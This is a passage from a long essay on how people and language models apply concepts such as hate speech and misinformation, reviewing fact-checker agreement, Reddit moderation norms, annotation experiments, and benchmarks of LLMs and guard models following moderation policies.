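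The researchers then read the other 228 pairs of articles. In 98, the organisations used different rating systems, since Snopes has extra labels such as "Satire" and "Scam". In 57, the claims differed slightly: Snopes had checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and PolitiFact whether only one did. In 59, the organisations had focused on different parts of a claim. The researchers attributed nearly all the rest to timing and found one real contradiction.

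That single contradiction understates the disagreement, because some of the 59 differences in focus are disagreements about what makes a claim misleading. When a rumour spread in 2022 that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes rated it "False". PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", because salaries had not changed but lawmakers' office budgets had grown. Counting all 59 as disagreements, along with the one contradiction, brings the rate to about 8% of the shared claims, which is still low.

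The shared claims were only 6.4% of those that Snopes checked, and they may have been unusually clear. Lee, Xiong and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Lim examined statements that presidential candidates made in 2016. Only 10% of the statements had been checked by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. A 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues compared three fact-checkers on broader subjects. They agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only one had examined the influence of racism.

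Fact-checkers seem to differ more in which claims they check than in their verdicts. About 29% of Snopes's articles rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. A moderator who learned from PolitiFact's archive would see far fewer examples of surprising claims that turned out to be right than one who learned from Snopes's. All of this evidence comes from American organisations, so it doesn't show whether fact-checkers in countries such as India and Turkey would agree as often.

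### A hundred communities on Reddit

Volunteers run the communities on the discussion site Reddit, and enforce their own norms as well as the company's rules. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large communities between May 2016 and March 2017. Since a comment normally appears in only one community, they estimated what the others would have done with it by training a separate program to imitate each community's moderators and running all 100 programs on every comment. They then grouped the communities whose programs tended to agree and sorted the comments into topics. Three annotators worked out which norm the comments in each topic had broken.

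*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018) describes 100 programs, each trained to predict which comments the moderators of one Reddit community would remove. At least 96 of the programs would remove comments that broke any of eight norms, including those against racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Another 21 norms applied in groups of communities and 15 in single ones. For instance, a forum for scientific questions removed explanations at high-school level, and several communities removed comments that only said thank you. The later *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lowered the cut-off to 85 programs and again found eight common norms.

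The study found a norm against slurs in nearly all of Reddit's large communities, but a norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants in only one group of three communities, which share videos, animated images and old photographs. Norms against posts like the German one about "gang rape specialists" are probably more common than the study found, because its programs judged a comment by its words and short phrases, without the surrounding conversation. They could learn to recognise a slur anywhere, but would easily miss a remark about having to "import rubbish from other countries", which is one of the researchers' examples of hostility to immigrants. The programs were also fairly inaccurate, scoring 71% on average on a test in which half of the comments were ones that moderators had removed.

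The eight common norms don't prove that the communities reached the same view independently, because Reddit's own policy applies to every community. Under one of these norms, moderators removed opposing views about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the community. However, the researchers' example is a crude insult to Trump's supporters, which would also count as a personal attack.

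*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), which covers 97 popular communities, found that moderators removed only one in twenty comments that violated the common norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. Bigotry was among the violations they removed most often, and misogynistic or vulgar comments were among those they removed least often. Many comments may have stayed up because no moderator saw them, but some communities expressly allow vulgar or sexual comments.

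### Whether only the boundary moves

Defenders of written definitions can accept these differences but argue that people everywhere agree about extreme cases and differ only on where to draw the line. If so, a single definition with local thresholds would work in every country.

The best test of this reply is *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person considered 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects, and said how much they would fine the author and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post ahead of others. The researchers rescaled everyone's answers to the same range, averaged them, and ranked the 66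 kinds from worst to mildest in each country.

Rankings are useful here because a country that was stricter about everything would still rank content in the same order as a lenient one. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, so the countries agree on much of the order but not all of it. Some of the difference must be due to chance, since each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country. Surveying the same country twice would show how much.

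Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content, as the reply predicts. Clickbait came last or next to last in all eight countries, and every country's top six included some harm to vulnerable groups such as children. But this pattern is partly a result of averaging. If half the countries rank something 1st and the other half rank it 61st, its average rank is 31, so content that divides countries sharply tends to end up in the middle. Countries also disagreed about some serious content, such as posts that sexualise minors, whose rank varied by 45 places between countries.

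Of the 18 kinds of content whose seriousness ranking varied by 33 places or more between countries, many concerned sex, crime, drugs or graphic images, and none was a form of hate speech, harassment or false news. Countries differed less on these three concepts. For example, Vietnam and Indonesia ranked false news and dehumanising hate speech as more serious than other countries did, and harassment ranked relatively high in Turkey and relatively low in Egypt. But participants judged how bad each post was, not whether it counted as hate speech, so these results can't show what any country counts as hate speech.

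For harassment and misinformation, the evidence mostly supports the idea of a moving boundary, though almost all of it is American. Large majorities consider threats harassment, and fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on plain falsehoods. Hate speech fits the idea less well, because countries' laws differ over which groups count as targets, including for extreme speech. A call to kill gay people, for example, falls outside the Syrian definition, even if other laws forbid it.

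People can agree on extreme cases without sharing a concept. For example, people who disagree about whether attacks on majorities count as hate speech can all condemn the noose. That disagreement is easy to put in writing, as are the differences between the laws, because a legislator or platform can add a group to a list or delete one. Disagreements are harder to settle with a definition when some people don't recognise an allusion or sarcasm. In those cases, a moderator would learn more from examples that local people had judged and explained.

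## Experiments with human judges

Supporters of written definitions and supporters of judged examples both expect their method to help people judge better. Researchers can test this by giving people one or the other, then measuring how often they agree with each other and how often they match the verdicts of the community whose concept they are applying. People can agree with each other without matching the community. Five moderators who remove every post agree perfectly, but in a community that removes one post in ten, 90% of their verdicts would be wrong.

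### Twitter's definition and the refugee tweets

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected 541 German tweets during the European refugee crisis by searching for hashtags such as #Rapefugees. Six researchers who knew the existing definitions of hate speech labeled the tweets, with two researchers labeling each one. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.38.

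The team then gave 20 of the tweets to 56 internet users, assigned at random to two groups. One group saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other group saw no definition and went by personal opinion. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | With the definition (25 people) | Without it (31 people) |
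|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Wanted it banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

Twitter's definition did change what people wanted done. People who weren't shown it often called a tweet hate speech but didn't want it banned, while those who were shown it gave the same answer to both questions in 482 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think that these people aligned their own opinions with the definition. But the definition is itself a prohibition, beginning "You may not promote violence", so anyone who decided that a tweet broke it had nearly decided that the tweet should be banned.

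The definition had much less effect on which tweets people found hateful. The share of people in one group who called a tweet hate speech correlated strongly with the share in the other (0.895). People seem to have interpreted the definition using a concept they already had, and to have disagreed about that concept as much as before.

The experiment shows that a short definition of the kind platforms publish doesn't bring strangers close to agreement, though with 56 people and 20 tweets it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Defenders of written definitions can fairly object to the wording of Twitter's text. It relied on "directly attack", the phrase that has caused Meta so much trouble, and its list of protected characteristics did not mention refugees, so readers had to decide whether an attack on refugees was an attack on their national origin or religion. Ross and colleagues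 also concluded that people need more detailed instructions.

### Rules against past cases

Chen and Zhang have run two tests with human judges of their method of deciding by precedent. In both tests, some people picked precedents from similar past cases that software had found, and the new case received the verdict most of those precedents shared. Other people judged the same cases using a list of written rules.

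For the 2023 version, Chen and Zhang recruited 156 American crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. One task was to say whether the author of a story on Reddit's forum about quarrels was in the wrong, and the other was to say whether a community's moderators had kept or removed a comment. Five people judged each case with each method. For each task, the researchers chose 48 hard cases where copying the verdict of the most similar past cases would be right at most half the time.

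The crowdworkers who marked precedents also gave their own verdict on each new case, and that verdict didn't have to match the precedents. This lets us separate the effect of seeing past cases from the effect of being bound by them.

| | Quarrels | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with rules | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy with past cases, own verdict | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy with past cases, bound by them | 59.2% | 61.7% |
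| Kappa with rules | −0.132 | −0.105 |
| Kappa when bound by past cases | 0.131 | 0.328 |

On these cases, judges using the written rules did no better than random guessing, which would have scored 50%. They also agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Binding precedents raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, although the gain for quarrels was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). A kappa of 0.328 is still low, but the cases were hard and the judges were unfamiliar with the communities.

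People bound by precedents agreed much more about verdicts than about reasons. Their agreement on which past cases applied was slightly below chance for both tasks, though a little higher than the other group's agreement on which rules applied. This looks odd, but binding can produce agreement among people who have no common idea of relevance. Suppose the software shows two moderators the same ten past cases, seven removed and three kept, and each moderator picks three at random. There are 120 ways to pick three cases out of ten. In 35 of them all three were removed, and in 63 two were removed and one kept, so

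P(remove) = (35 + 63) / 120 = 0.82

P(same verdict) = 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70

The moderators agree 70% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin, because the software gave them the same pool of cases. Higher agreement alone therefore doesn't show that people understood the concept better. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because the pool's verdicts were often wrong in these cases and picking precedents at random would mostly have reproduced them. The people who chose the precedents must have recognised some of the relevant ones.

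### Members judging for their own community

Crowdworkers may know little about the communities whose verdicts they are trying to match. For the 2025 version, Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people who used one of three Reddit communities, about games, COVID-19 and quarrels, to judge comments from that community. This time the task for the quarrels forum was also to decide whether a comment should stay up. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. All had seen toxic content online, and the researchers separated those who had been its target from those who hadn't, because earlier work had found that the two groups rate posts differently.

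Each person judged ten cases, using either rules or 15 past cases for each new one. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate people were with past cases than with rules, and the same comparison for a language model, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Group | People bound by past cases | People free to decide | Language model bound by past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +16.0 | no significant gain | +32.9 |
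| COVID-19 | +23.3 | no significant gain | +23.9 |
| Quarrels | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, not a target | +16.7 | no significant gain | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, a target | +19.1 | no significant gain | +20.8 |

These gains are large, but they come from few judgments. The researchers aimed for three people per method on each batch of ten comments, and the COVID-19 community had only one batch. Its gain of 23.3 points therefore depends on about six people and ten comments.

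GPT-3.5, the language model in the 2023 version, also did better with precedents. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 87.5% on quarrels and from 70.8% to 93.8% on comments. Its training data may have included posts from these communities, though Chen and Zhang doubt that it included the verdicts. They didn't test in either version whether a model does better by merely reading past cases, so we don't know whether the language models gained from reading them or only from being bound by them. In 2025 they couldn't test this, because all the cases together wouldn't fit into the model's input.

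### Binding and looking

In four of the five groups, people who had seen 15 past cases and could then decide freely did no better than people who had read rules. When the verdict was instead set by the majority of the cases that those same people had marked as precedents, accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher than with rules. The gain came from binding the verdict to the precedents, and seeing the cases had little detectable effect. With so few people, a modest advantage of free verdicts over rules might not have reached significance, but free verdicts were also close to chance in the 2023 results.

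People must often have marked a case as relevant and then not followed its verdict. Chen and Zhang think binding helps because it removes the judge's own subjectivity from the last step. This makes binding precedents more like rules than their supporters might like, because the judge chooses the relevant cases but a fixed procedure then counts the verdicts and breaks ties in favour of the most similar case. Moderators could use this method without learning anything about hate speech.

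The quarrels forum was an exception. Seeing past cases helped people there by 20 points, but requiring them to follow those cases removed most of the gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's moderators are unusually tolerant of ambiguous comments, which would leave less for precedents to clarify. That might explain why the requirement didn't help, but it doesn't explain the gain from seeing the cases.

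These results count against the weak claim for judged examples, which is that people who study them apply a concept better than people who only read a definition. But nobody in the experiments studied the examples for long. A direct test would have people work through several hundred judged posts, take the posts away, and compare their verdicts on new ones with those of people who had studied a definition. People may also overestimate how much examples help them. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with crowdworkers who labeled misogynistic tweets and found the examples in their instructions useful for ambiguous cases. That is a reason to include examples, but the free verdicts in Chen and Zhang's experiments suggest that people can feel helped without judging more accurately.

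Applying binding precedents is also slow. Participants in the 2025 study needed 30 to 45 minutes for ten cases, whichever method they used, while Facebook's reviewers had seconds for each post. Fewer precedents might be enough. For two of the groups, accuracy levelled off after three or five past cases, but for the games community it was still rising at ten.

### What counted as accurate

Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with past verdicts. For comments, the correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. For toxicity, it was the average rating that members of the same group had given the post earlier, rounded to a whole number. The precedents came from the same collections, so people who used them saw how those moderators and raters had judged similar posts.

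Scoring judges against moderators' actual decisions is reasonable if the aim is to apply a community's concept as its members do, but it gives precedents an advantage over rules. Suppose the moderators of a games forum have a rule against advertising but usually let small developers promote their work. On these comments, judges who follow the precedents will score higher than judges who apply the rule correctly. The experiment can't show whether the rule or the practice was better.

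The disadvantage was greater in the toxicity task, because both groups got the same list of rules although they rated posts differently. Readers could not tell from the list whether people who had been targets of abuse would give a certain insult a 3 or a 4, but they could tell from that group's past ratings of similar insults. Some of the gain may therefore come from people using precedents to learn where on the scale a group places a post, which a written note to each group might have taught them as well.

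A method that scores well by this standard can also preserve mistakes. If Facebook had required its reviewers to follow its own verdicts in 2017, they would have been highly accurate measured against those verdicts while still protecting white men and leaving up attacks on black children.

### Telling and showing in the laboratory

Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing the concept, so that they know the right answer. In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired people online as teacher and learner in a game with coloured shapes, each of which won or lost a point. The teacher knew which shapes won points, and the learner moved around the screen collecting shapes. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner said which of the eight kinds of coloured shape won points.

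The objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. The simplest concept depended on one feature, such as "blue is good", and a harder one combined two, such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who got messages did better overall, and their advantage grew as the concept became more complex. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. They might see the teacher collect mostly triangles and conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

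Moderators could make the same mistake when learning from a file of judged posts. Many rules fit any set of verdicts, and if people tend to choose the simplest, a moderator might conclude from the German post and others like it that every criticism of immigration is hateful. A one-sentence explanation could prevent this if the trainer can say which features matter.

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers let some of the teachers see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught in writing could not write "blue squares" and had to refer to particular objects, for example by their position on the screen. Their learners did much worse, especially with the harder concept. Teachers who demonstrated did as well without seeing the features as with them, because most of them simply collected as many points as possible.

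*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) describes an earlier version of the game. Learners whose teachers wrote messages scored 100 points on average when the teachers could see the colours and shapes, but only 59 when they couldn't, the same as learners with no teacher. Learners who watched demonstrations scored 98 and 105 in the same two conditions. Players who could see the value of every object scored 168, so none of the teaching came close to conveying the whole concept.

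Potter Stewart thought he could recognise hard-core pornography but couldn't say which features made it so, a little like the teachers who couldn't see the features. The game suggests that someone like him would teach better by showing examples. But the teachers in the game were always right about which objects were good, and their learners could see every feature that mattered. A new moderator looking at a name in triple brackets sees only part of what matters.

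*Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute summary, describes experiments by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues in which teachers could use words, example pictures or both. When teachers could produce as much material as they liked, words and examples worked equally well, and using both worked best. When they could produce only a little, words were more reliable.

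Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers assumed in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (2019) that words are best for setting rough limits to a category and examples for making finer adjustments. The results of the 2020 game suggest the opposite. Learners who watched found out roughly that circles were good, while those who got messages from teachers who could see the colours learned which colour of circle was worth most. Whether words or examples convey a fine detail better probably depends on whether it has a name. A teacher can write "pink circle" but would struggle to describe one shade among several similar ones. In hate speech, the target of a post is usually easy to name, but the point at which mockery becomes contempt is not. That favours a written list of protected groups accompanied by examples of mockery.

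### Knowing the rule and following the case

People who know a rule may still be swayed by examples. The psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed this in 1991 with drawings of imaginary animals. They told people that an animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features, such as long legs or spots, and otherwise a "digger". People practised on a small set of animals and then sorted new ones. Some of the new animals closely resembled a practice animal of the opposite kind. People misclassified these much more often than new animals that resembled a practice animal of the same kind, even though they knew the rule and it gave a clear answer for every animal.

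This suggests that a platform can't simply choose between definitions and examples. Moderators who start with only a definition collect examples as they work and, according to exemplar theory, will compare new posts with the ones they remember. Someone who has just removed a post calling immigrants rapists may then remove a sarcastic post about immigrants because it looks similar, even if the policy allows it. Rules that count features seem especially prone to this error. Brown and Sinclair's test for hate speech, which requires similarity in at least four of five respects, has the same form as the rule about builders.

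The animals were much simpler than posts, and the judges practised only briefly. Experienced moderators may learn to check the rule when a post's resemblance to an earlier one misleads them, or they may be swayed more by resemblance because they remember many more posts. Hiding the verdicts on earlier posts would not remove this influence, because moderators remember the verdicts they gave themselves.

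### The wording and order of the questions

The layout of the task can also change how many posts people call hateful. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and could reread the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

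| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensiveness | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensiveness, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People labeled the fewest tweets as hate speech, and the fewest as offensive, when both options were on one screen. Kern and colleagues think this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Survey researchers have long known that people save effort by choosing an answer that is good enough, so some may have ticked only one box for a tweet that deserved two.

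In both pairs of layouts, people found slightly more hate speech when the researchers asked about it first. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which the difference was larger. People labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Someone who sees an ugly tweet may want to object to it right away, and so may call it hateful if that question comes first.

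The majority labels from any two layouts agreed only moderately about hate speech (alpha between 0.48 and 0.60). Much of the disagreement would have occurred even if the layouts had been identical, because each layout had different people, and panels of three often reach different majorities on divisive posts. A fair comparison would also need to measure how well two separate panels agree when they use the same layout.

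Kern and colleagues point out that if each tweet has a correct label, the layout is a source of error. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, the researcher who designs the screen is unintentionally changing the concept of hate speech. All five layouts used the same definition and examples, so in that case neither the definition nor the examples fully determined the concept.

Annotators' labeling also changes over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labeled texts by sentiment. The average number of identical labels in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. The trend was clear for only two of the three people, and the task wasn't labeling hate speech, but a tired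 moderator has similar reasons to repeat the last answer. Mood can matter too. One of the crowdworkers who labeled misogynistic tweets described days of thinking "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choosing "non-hate speech".

Such effects complicate any study that explains verdicts by annotators' characteristics. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how these characteristics affect labels for offensive and hateful language, and lists task setup and item order among the influences it leaves out.

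In Ross and colleagues' experiment, seeing Twitter's definition lowered the share of tweets that people called hate speech by 7.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, changing only the layout moved that share by up to 6.7 points, almost as much. The screens in Chen and Zhang's experiments also differed, since one group ticked rules and the other went through up to 15 past cases. That might explain some of the difference between rules and precedents, but it can't explain the difference between bound and free verdicts, because the same people gave both on the same screen.

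## What language models do with definitions and examples

Large platforms increasingly rely on software to moderate posts. If that software is a language model, the platform can put its written policy or past posts with their verdicts into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Either way, the model already has some concept of hate speech from its training. The internet users in Ross and colleagues' experiment also had their own concept, and Twitter's definition hardly changed which tweets they found hateful.

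### Definitions that contradict the model

Researchers can find out whether a model uses a definition by giving it a wrong one. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) did this with four models in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*. One of their tests used posts from HateXplain, which are labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The researchers wrote a definition for each label and then swapped the definitions, so that a prompt might define "hate speech" as ordinary, harmless content. Three definitions can be matched to three labels in six ways, only one of which is right. The scores below are Matthews correlations, which are 1 if every label is correct, 0 if the model does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse.

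| Model | Correct arrangement | Average of the five wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that ignored the definitions would score the same in both columns. To see what a fully obedient model would score, suppose that GPT-4 applied whatever definitions it received and that its mistakes fell evenly on the two wrong labels. It saw the same number of posts for each label, so a score of 0.42 means it was right about 61% of the time. Three of the wrong arrangements swap two definitions and leave the third in place, and an obedient GPT-4 would score 0 on those. The other two move all three definitions, and there it would score about −0.21. The average is

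(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.21)) / 5 = −0.08

The actual score of 0.27 is about 30% of the way from 0.42 (ignoring the definitions) to −0.08 (following them). Even that may overstate how closely GPT-4 followed the definitions, because contradictory instructions could make a model answer more erratically. Mohammadi and colleagues write in one place that models often fall back on what they learned in training and in another that models generally give priority to the supplied definitions. The hate speech scores fit the first statement better.

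A correct definition didn't help GPT-4 much either. In a further test, it scored 0.33 on HateXplain with no definition, 0.36 with one written by experts, and 0.30 with that definition and some examples. These differences are too small to rely on, since GPT-4 scored 0.42, 0.44 and 0.36 in three tests that all used correct definitions.

The study also covered a fact-checking task, in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim from Wikipedia. GPT-4's score fell from 0.32 to 0.16 when the researchers swapped the definitions. The three smaller models scored 0.13 or less even with the correct definitions, so swapping them could make little difference.

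GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are smaller, so these results are a poor guide to current models. A more lasting limitation is that Mohammadi and colleagues used plainly wrong definitions, such as "normal" meaning hateful. They deliberately left out definitions on which experts disagree, because a change in score would be hard to interpret. The results therefore don't show whether a model that has picked up Mari Matsuda's concept of hate speech, which depends on a history of oppression, will switch to one that protects majorities too. A platform might well want to know this, and researchers could test it by supplying each definition in turn and checking whether the verdict on "white devil" changes.

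### Adding clauses

Melis and colleagues gave three small models correct definitions of different lengths. They built the definitions from the elements of their taxonomy and worded each element the same way every time, so the definitions differed only in which elements they included. The models then labeled three collections of 3,901 texts each: the invented sentences of *HateCheck*, difficult cases that people had written or selected to challenge software, and real social media posts.

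The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the model was right to flag, and recall is the share of posts it should have flagged that it did flag.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One might expect a model to do best with the definition that came with each collection, since the labels are based on that concept. Melis and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest, then multiplying by 100. Each cell in the table gives the score with no definition, then the score with the collection's own.

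| Collection | LLaMA-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HateCheck* | 84.8, 76.7 | 78.6, 75.1 | 72.2, 76.0 |
| Difficult cases | 72.1, 73.9 | 56.1, 53.8 | 61.0, 62.4 |
| Real posts | 75.9, 74.2 | 79.1, 77.1 | 74.2, 74.8 |

The collection's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine comparisons. The researchers suspect LLaMA-3 had seen the *HateCheck* sentences in training, so its very high score on them without a definition may be misleading. Flan-T5 did better with any definition than with none. Mistral gained most on the difficult cases, where its score rose from 56.1 to 62.2 with a definition that listed group characteristics, described possible harms and mentioned coded or ironic hate speech.

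In six of the nine comparisons, the best of the 18 definitions in the experiment worked better than giving no definition. But a definition picked for having the highest score will have scored well partly by luck, and a platform has to choose its wording before seeing the scores.

Individual clauses did roughly what their wording suggests, with side effects. A sentence stating that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech cut Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that look hateful from 34.8% to 23.3%. It also made the model miss more slurs in disguised spelling, raising that error rate from 20.8% to 29.2%. A clause about implicit hate reduced both kinds of error, but by less.

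All three models did worst on sentences that oppose hate speech, such as one that calls people bigots for saying they hate gay people. LLaMA-3 got 94% of these wrong. Melis and colleagues' exception clause doesn't cover people who quote hateful words to condemn them. The models might have done better with a definition that exempted these people, as Meta's policy does.

### Bluesky's policy at four lengths

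For *ModerationBench*, Majumdar and colleagues labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves and tested newer models on them. The posts form four sets of 1,000, each for a different purpose.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | evenly from all posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | posts that Bluesky had labeled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
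| Near-moderated | the unlabeled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | posts by verified news media, universities, governments and the like | 0% |

The prompts contained the policy at one of four levels of detail. The shortest had only a one-sentence description of each label. The next two added either Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the policy, or detailed notes on what each label covers. The fullest had all three. The detailed notes were partly the researchers' own work, since they used the language model Claude Sonnet to turn Hive's documentation of its labeling software into policy points. For "intolerance", "rude" and "threat", which human moderators apply, the researchers had only a few phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. So the notes were least detailed for the labels closest to hate speech and harassment.

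With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers had. The detailed notes roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Much of the added detail describes what the model should leave up, including crude language aimed at a situation instead of a person, harsh political criticism, and threats that are obviously exaggeration or dark humour. The guidelines helped less consistently than the notes.

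With the full policy, the models scored as follows on the random posts. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's labels on the random posts were all correct, but they missed nearly nine in ten of the unsafe ones. Gemini found two thirds of the unsafe posts, but almost half of its flags were wrong. Which is better depends on whether missed posts or wrong flags matter more to a platform, while F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. All four models scored 0.92 on the moderated posts, only slightly above the 0.91 that flagging every post in that set would score.

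### One policy, two readings

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict on the moderated posts. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma never cited 50%, Qwen never cited 47%, and 71 were never cited by either model. Many of the uncited rules were in the community guidelines.

These results don't show that a platform could delete the rules the models never quoted. The guidelines also cover spam, copyright and impersonation, which have little to do with the nine labels in this set. The models quoted rules after giving their verdicts, so a quotation may be a justification found afterwards, and a rule that a model never quoted may still have influenced its verdict. Deleting the uncited rules and rerunning the test would show whether they affect the verdicts.

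When Gemma and Qwen gave a post the same label, they tended to cite the same rules. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 for those posts and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. One such post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labeled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence against groups, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the permission for provocative political commentary. Both clauses are in Bluesky's policy, which doesn't rank one above the other. A court that followed precedent would have to rank them in the first such case, and under John Horty's model of precedent, that ranking would bind later judges.

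For each disputed post, two of the researchers independently chose whether they preferred the label from Gemma, Qwen, both or neither. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27), and when one model had labeled a post "rude" and the other "safe", they preferred the same label only 40% of the time. The team's agreement on the whole collection was much higher (kappa = 0.81), though the two kappas aren't strictly comparable because the disputed posts are a harder subset. Still, the researchers knew the policy well enough to write a shared codebook for it, and they often disagreed about which model had applied it correctly. This counts against the idea that the models disagreed because one of them had misapplied the policy.

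### Models trained for the task

Developers have also trained models specifically to judge content against a policy. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms, mainly to screen what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer, but users can replace the list with their own in the prompt. Shieldstral, released in 2026, was trained to work with a different policy each time. Majumdar and colleagues compared each with a general-purpose model from the same family.

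| Model | Policy in the prompt | Random posts flagged | F1 on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | its own list | 11.5% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.35 |

Given the new policy, Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms and scored higher, but it still missed targeted insults and some nudity, both of which Bluesky's policy describes. Its training seems to have given it a concept of unsafe content that a new definition could only partly change, as with GPT-4 and the swapped labels.

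Shieldstral's poor score has a different explanation. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one for each label, and counted the post as unsafe if the model answered yes to any of them. Suppose that it wrongly says yes to 4% of the questions about harmless posts, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one wrong yes is

1 − 0.96^10 = 0.34

which is about the share of random posts that it flagged. A stricter cut-off might have removed many of the false alarms, but the researchers used the default. Shieldstral is also much smaller than the Mistral model in the comparison, with 3 billion parameters against 24 billion. The test therefore shows that Shieldstral doesn't work well on Bluesky without adjustment, and leaves open whether training a model on many policies helps it to follow a new one.

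Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take instructions in ordinary language but can only return a choice from a list, a probability or a score. In one test, the models had to decide which of 41 categories of Facebook's hate speech policy a sentence violated, if any. Across five collections of moderation decisions, Jev often matched or beat specialised systems. Its stated confidence also helped to pick out doubtful cases for human review, though not in every test.

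### Thirty-seven personal filters

Platforms usually start with a written policy, but individual users who want to hide unpleasant comments have only their own reactions. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had attracted a flood of comments. Each person first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", and the study measured how well a filter reproduced those judgments, whether or not the person could explain them.

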